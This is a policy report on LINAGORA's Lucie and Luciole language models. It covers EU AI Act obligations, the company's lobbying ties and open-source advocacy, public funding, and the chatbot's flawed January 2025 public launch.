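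The rules on models require little of LINAGORA that it wouldn't do anyway, because it already publishes most of what a company building on Lucie would want to know. They are a greater burden on Mistral, which is more secretive. Even so, Mistral was the first leading AI company to agree to sign the code, ahead of OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). That same month, Mistral joined other European companies in asking the EU to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years.

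### The rules in December 2026

The EU granted part of that request. Its first substantive amendment to the Act, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review explains. The rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products now start in August 2028. The amendment rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, so the duties on general-purpose models remain.

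The Commission has also been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can demand information, evaluate a model and restrict its sale. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the ceiling is therefore €15 million, which could ruin a small developer. The AI Office promises to act proportionately, and a fine near that size for a missing summary seems very unlikely.

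Lucie has until 2 August 2027 to comply because it was on the market before 2 August 2025. The European Open Source AI Index dates its chat version to February 2025. The Luciole models that OpenLLM France released in 2026 presumably have no such grace period. For the 8B model, LINAGORA should already have a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, and the Commission could now penalise it for lacking either.

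The postponed high-risk rules could still affect LINAGORA's customers, or LINAGORA itself if it sells finished products. OpenLLM France's website names education as an important goal and describes work on models to support teachers and pupils. The Act treats some AI systems used in education as high-risk. For example, a tool built on Luciole that graded pupils' exams would probably have to meet these rules from December 2027, and the model's open licence would not exempt it.

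## What does LINAGORA ask of governments, and through which bodies?

The AI Act places little burden on LINAGORA, and the company's requests to governments instead concern how the state buys software, which projects it funds and who gets time on public supercomputers. The fullest statement of these requests is an open letter from November 2025, which 44 other organisations also signed. The CNLL, the French association of open-source software companies, goes further and wants the EU to require public bodies to buy open-source software. It is unclear whether LINAGORA belongs to the CNLL, so the company may not share the association's demands.

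### Zapolsky's own posts

Zapolsky's best-documented public office was his seat on the French Digital Council (CNNum), which advises the government on digital policy. CNNum (2018) lists him among ten representatives of the digital economy on a new 30-member council, which the prime minister announced in May 2018. Members served unpaid for two years and sat as individuals, so Zapolsky did not hold the seat on LINAGORA's behalf. In 2017 he had been a parliamentary candidate for President Emmanuel Macron's party, according to *Linagora à l'Assemblée Nationale ?* (Faya, 2017), a post on a French free-software forum.

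The council formed its working group on the digital economy and start-ups around Zapolsky and Nathalie Collin of the postal group La Poste, according to CNNum's *Rapport d'activité 2018*. It is harder to tell how far he shaped the council's views on sovereignty. The council's end-of-term report, *Bilan de mandature 2018*, mentions a 2019 *Le Monde* article in which "some" members called for limits on the digital giants to protect functions that belong to the state. The term ended in 2020, three years before Maudet started OpenLLM France, so Zapolsky cannot have used the seat to promote LINAGORA's language models.

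The investor site Zonebourse also lists him as a director of Syntec Numérique, a large trade association for French software and IT services companies. This is weak evidence, because the entry gives no dates and lists the post as current, although Syntec Numérique became part of a new association, Numeum, in 2021. It is unconfirmed whether he also held office in the FniLL, a federation of free-software companies.

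### The company's ties to trade bodies

The CNLL grew out of 12 regional clusters in 2010 and represents more than 200 companies. Both clusters and individual companies can apply to join, according to its membership form, *Demande d'adhésion* (2025). Systematic is the cluster for the Paris region, where LINAGORA has its headquarters. According to Systematic Paris-Region's *Carte d'identité 2026* (2026), the cluster's open-source members appear in the CNLL's directory, and the cluster lobbies French and European authorities through the CNLL and APELL, the European association of open-source businesses.

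The recorded tie between LINAGORA and Systematic is commercial. Open Source Experience's *LINAGORA* (2025) shows that the company had a stand at Systematic's trade fair in 2025, and Goodtech describes it as a Gold sponsor in 2026, its sixth consecutive year taking part. Sponsors of the fair are customers of the cluster, but not necessarily members. If LINAGORA were a member, the CNLL would speak for it indirectly. The chairman of Systematic's open-source hub, Pierre Baudracco, comes from BlueMind, whose e-mail software competes with LINAGORA's.

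| Body | Tie | Kind of tie |
|---|---|---|
| French Digital Council | Zapolsky sat on it from 2018 to 2020 | Personal appointment |
| Syntec Numérique | Zapolsky may have been a director | Office, weakly documented |
| CNLL | Unconfirmed | – |
| APELL | Signed the November 2025 letter separately from LINAGORA | Shared campaign |
| OW2, an open-source community | LINAGORA's project featured at its 2025 conference | Speaking |
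| Systematic | LINAGORA sponsors its fair and exhibits there | Sponsorship |
| Open Buro | LINAGORA is one of ten participants | Membership |

OW2 lists the CNLL as one of its *Associate Organizations*, but this does not show what status LINAGORA itself has in OW2.

LINAGORA's closest link to the state is Open Buro, an alliance that also includes DINUM, the French government's digital directorate. The alliance wants to certify that office programs from different makers work together, much as the Wi-Fi Alliance does for wireless devices. Its first specification is for a file picker, the window in which a user chooses a file. The specification is modest, but it addresses a weakness of small suppliers, since Microsoft sells a complete suite whose parts already work together. Goodtech, which describes the plan, carries LINAGORA's product menu at the top of its pages, so its account is probably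 close to the company's own.

France and the EU keep public registers of lobbyists. According to HATVP's *Représentants d'intérêts* (2025), the French register lets citizens see who deals with officials while public decisions are being made. The EU Transparency Register also covers what lobbyists spend. It is unclear whether LINAGORA has an entry in either register, or whether it has answered any EU consultation in its own name. Its lobbying budget is therefore unknown and can't be compared with the American giants' spending, which Zapolsky has complained about.

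### The letter of November 2025

On 13 November 2025, shortly before a European summit on digital sovereignty, LINAGORA and the other signatories wrote to Macron, German chancellor Friedrich Merz and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, helped prepare the letter, and Open Source Initiative's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025) reproduces it.

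The signatories want governments to rewrite tender procedures and templates that favour proprietary software, and to remove administrative obstacles for open-source vendors. Such vendors often charge nothing for a licence and earn their money from support, so a tender built around licence prices presumably suits them badly. The signatories also want officials to consider sovereignty, total cost and interoperability (how well a product works with others). This is a mild request, since a ministry could consider all three and still buy from Microsoft.

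The second demand is for dedicated money to develop and maintain open-source AI and other basic software. It would come from a new EU Sovereign Tech Fund, the European Competitiveness Fund and national programmes. Maintenance needs funding because thousands of companies may rely on a free program without any of them paying to repair it. The letter gives no amounts, so it is hard to say whether the money would be enough to train a competitive model or only to maintain existing software.

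The signatories ask governments to reserve capacity on publicly funded machines, such as the AI factories (EU-backed computing centres for AI developers), for open-source and public-interest AI, with little bureaucracy. The capacity would serve research, development and deployment, and deployment could become the expensive part. LINAGORA had to train Lucie only once, whereas a chatbot for schools uses processors for as long as pupils talk to it. Machines reserved for the chatbot would not be available to researchers, and the state would in effect be subsidising a service that competes with commercial ones. The signatories do not settle who should have priority.

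The other two demands, which are cheaper, are that governments make more public-sector data available to open-source developers and that existing EU innovation centres help organisations use open-source AI. The data would be particularly useful to LINAGORA, which is short of good French text.

The letter's signatories never define open-source AI, though. They describe open source as technology that people may freely use, inspect, adapt and share, but don't say whether developers must publish or even describe their training data. Mistral, which keeps its data secret, signed too. This vagueness probably helped to assemble such a broad coalition, but it means governments could meet the demand for funding by giving all the money to open-weight models. The signatories also don't ask governments to prefer European suppliers. Red Hat, an American company that already sells open-source software to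 French ministries, also signed and could benefit from easier tenders as much as LINAGORA.

### The CNLL and the Cloud and AI Development Act

The CNLL has asked for binding rules, mainly in the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed on 3 June 2026 together with a strategy for open source. It has campaigned for two principles for over ten years. Under "open source first", public bodies would choose open-source software unless they had a good reason not to. Under "public money, public code", they would publish the software that taxpayers pay for. In its 3 June press release, *European open source strategy* (2026), the CNLL complained that the Commission had weakened both principles since a draft that circulated in late May.

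Although Article 41 has "open source first" in its title, it only commits the EU and its member states to "encourage" public bodies to use open-source components, and only in cloud and AI systems. Buyers may weigh functions, security, total cost and "other relevant, duly justified objective criteria". The CNLL argues that this last phrase would let officials justify almost any purchase after the fact, especially since they would not have to document how they compared the options.

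Article 42 is even weaker. It would require a public body that publishes its own code under an open-source licence to list it in a catalogue connected to the EU's, but it would not require the body to publish any code. It also excludes code that a contractor wrote and still owns, even if the state paid for it. The CNLL's reading of both articles looks right, based on the wording it quotes.

A French law has used the same verb, "encourage", for free software since 2016. According to the CNLL, the national health data platform still went to Microsoft's cloud, the École polytechnique began a move to Microsoft 365 that it later abandoned, and the Education Ministry signed large contracts with non-European software companies. These cases show that officials can ignore encouragement, but a stricter verb might not have changed much. A French law of 2013 already gives free software priority in higher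 education, and the CNLL says that nobody has ever fully applied it. The CNLL's request for a documented, auditable assessment of every exception may therefore matter more than the word "encourage", since an auditor or a losing bidder could check the assessment.

The association did welcome parts of the package. The Commission wants a European network of government open-source offices, although France dismantled its own in early 2024. It also plans a scheme to maintain important open-source programs and, if necessary, continue them as separate versions. The planned budget rose from €1 billion to €2 billion over seven years, including private money. That is roughly €290 million a year, about 0.1 per cent of what Asterès estimates European companies spend on American cloud services and software.

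For AI, the CNLL wants EU law to adopt the Open Source AI Definition. This would help LINAGORA more than anything in the letter it signed. Lucie appears to meet the definition and Mistral's Mixtral failed it, so a purchasing preference based on the definition would finally reward LINAGORA commercially for disclosing its data.

The CNLL also opposes any extra requirement in public tenders for "open governance", which gives outsiders a say in how a project is run. It fears this would exclude most European publishers and favour foundations that depend on American and Chinese money. It may well be right, but its position serves suppliers better than customers, since a ministry has good reason to ask what happens to a program if the only company behind it loses interest.

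The proposal does not bind anyone until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agree on a final text, and both can amend it. In June 2026 the CNLL expected the fight over the wording to last another twelve months, until mid-2027.

### Public money and the company's own interest

LINAGORA has already received some of what the letter asks for. It won a call for projects under France 2030, the government's investment plan. OpenLLM France describes the resulting project as two years of research with funding from Bpifrance, the public investment bank. The consortium has nine official partners and twelve associates. One participant, the Nancy computer science laboratory LORIA, confirms that the developers trained Lucie on Jean Zay, the public supercomputer.

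In return for the public funding, anyone may download Lucie and Luciole, including companies that compete with LINAGORA, and researchers can reuse most of the training text. A grant for a closed model would have left both the model and the text with the company. LINAGORA still keeps the experience of training the models, which few French companies have, and it can sell services around them.

LINAGORA also sells to the public bodies whose purchasing rules it wants to change. Its home page advertises contracts through Gigalis and Canut, two central purchasing bodies for public institutions, and names the European Parliament as a user of its transcription software, LinTO. Few of its proposals would cost it money, while easier tenders would bring it more of this business and maintenance funding could pay for the kind of support it already sells.

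### The launch of Lucie

In January 2025, LINAGORA opened a public chatbot based on Lucie at lucie.chat. Users soon found that it could not do simple arithmetic. It answered 17 instead of 25 when asked for 5 × (3 + 2), and it gave the square root of a goat as 1, according to *Le Bonbon*. It also described the taste of cow's eggs and estimated that the holes in a Gruyère cheese weigh 10 to 20 grams. More seriously, it would imitate Adolf Hitler if a user asked politely, Sugy reported in *Le Figaro*. LINAGORA closed the site on Saturday 25 January.

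Government backing made the embarrassment worse. An Education Ministry account for teachers of literature had announced on X that Lucie was open to the public and should be adapted for education during 2025. Readers could easily conclude that a chatbot that had described cow's eggs as real would soon be in every classroom. LINAGORA's developers replied that the ministry was not yet part of the project, although the France 2030 funding required them to work on educational uses. Abroad, Yadav (2025) appeared under the headline *AI Chatbot Backed by French Government Bids World "Au Revoir"*, which emphasized the state's role.

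In a statement that evening, LINAGORA called the release premature. It described Lucie as an academic research project and admitted it had only partly trained the model to follow instructions. It had wrongly thought it could put the site online anyway, partly to collect examples for further training, and it said it should have warned users about the model's limits. Sugy quotes a grammatical error in the statement's apology for getting carried away, which suggests LINAGORA wrote it in a hurry.

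Most of this explanation is convincing, because a model fresh from its main training phase needs a good deal of further training before it answers questions sensibly or refuses bad requests. But the excuse that Lucie was limited because it had access only to French, open-source data is unconvincing, at least as *Le Figaro* reports it, since Lucie's training mix contained as much English as French.

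Maudet told critics that the debate showed demand for European technology. It showed interest, but people who visit a site to mock it are not customers. Schools or ministries that kept using the model after the novelty wore off would be better evidence of demand.

The launch reflects worse on how LINAGORA and the ministry presented Lucie than on the decision to fund it with public money. The money was for research, and the research produced open models that improved a lot, as Luciole's results on French regional knowledge show. Progress on the promise to schools has been slower. The ministry had expected a version for education by December 2025, but that month Open Source Experience's *LUCIE Unveiled* (2025) announced a talk that still had "adapting to teaching needs" on its programme.
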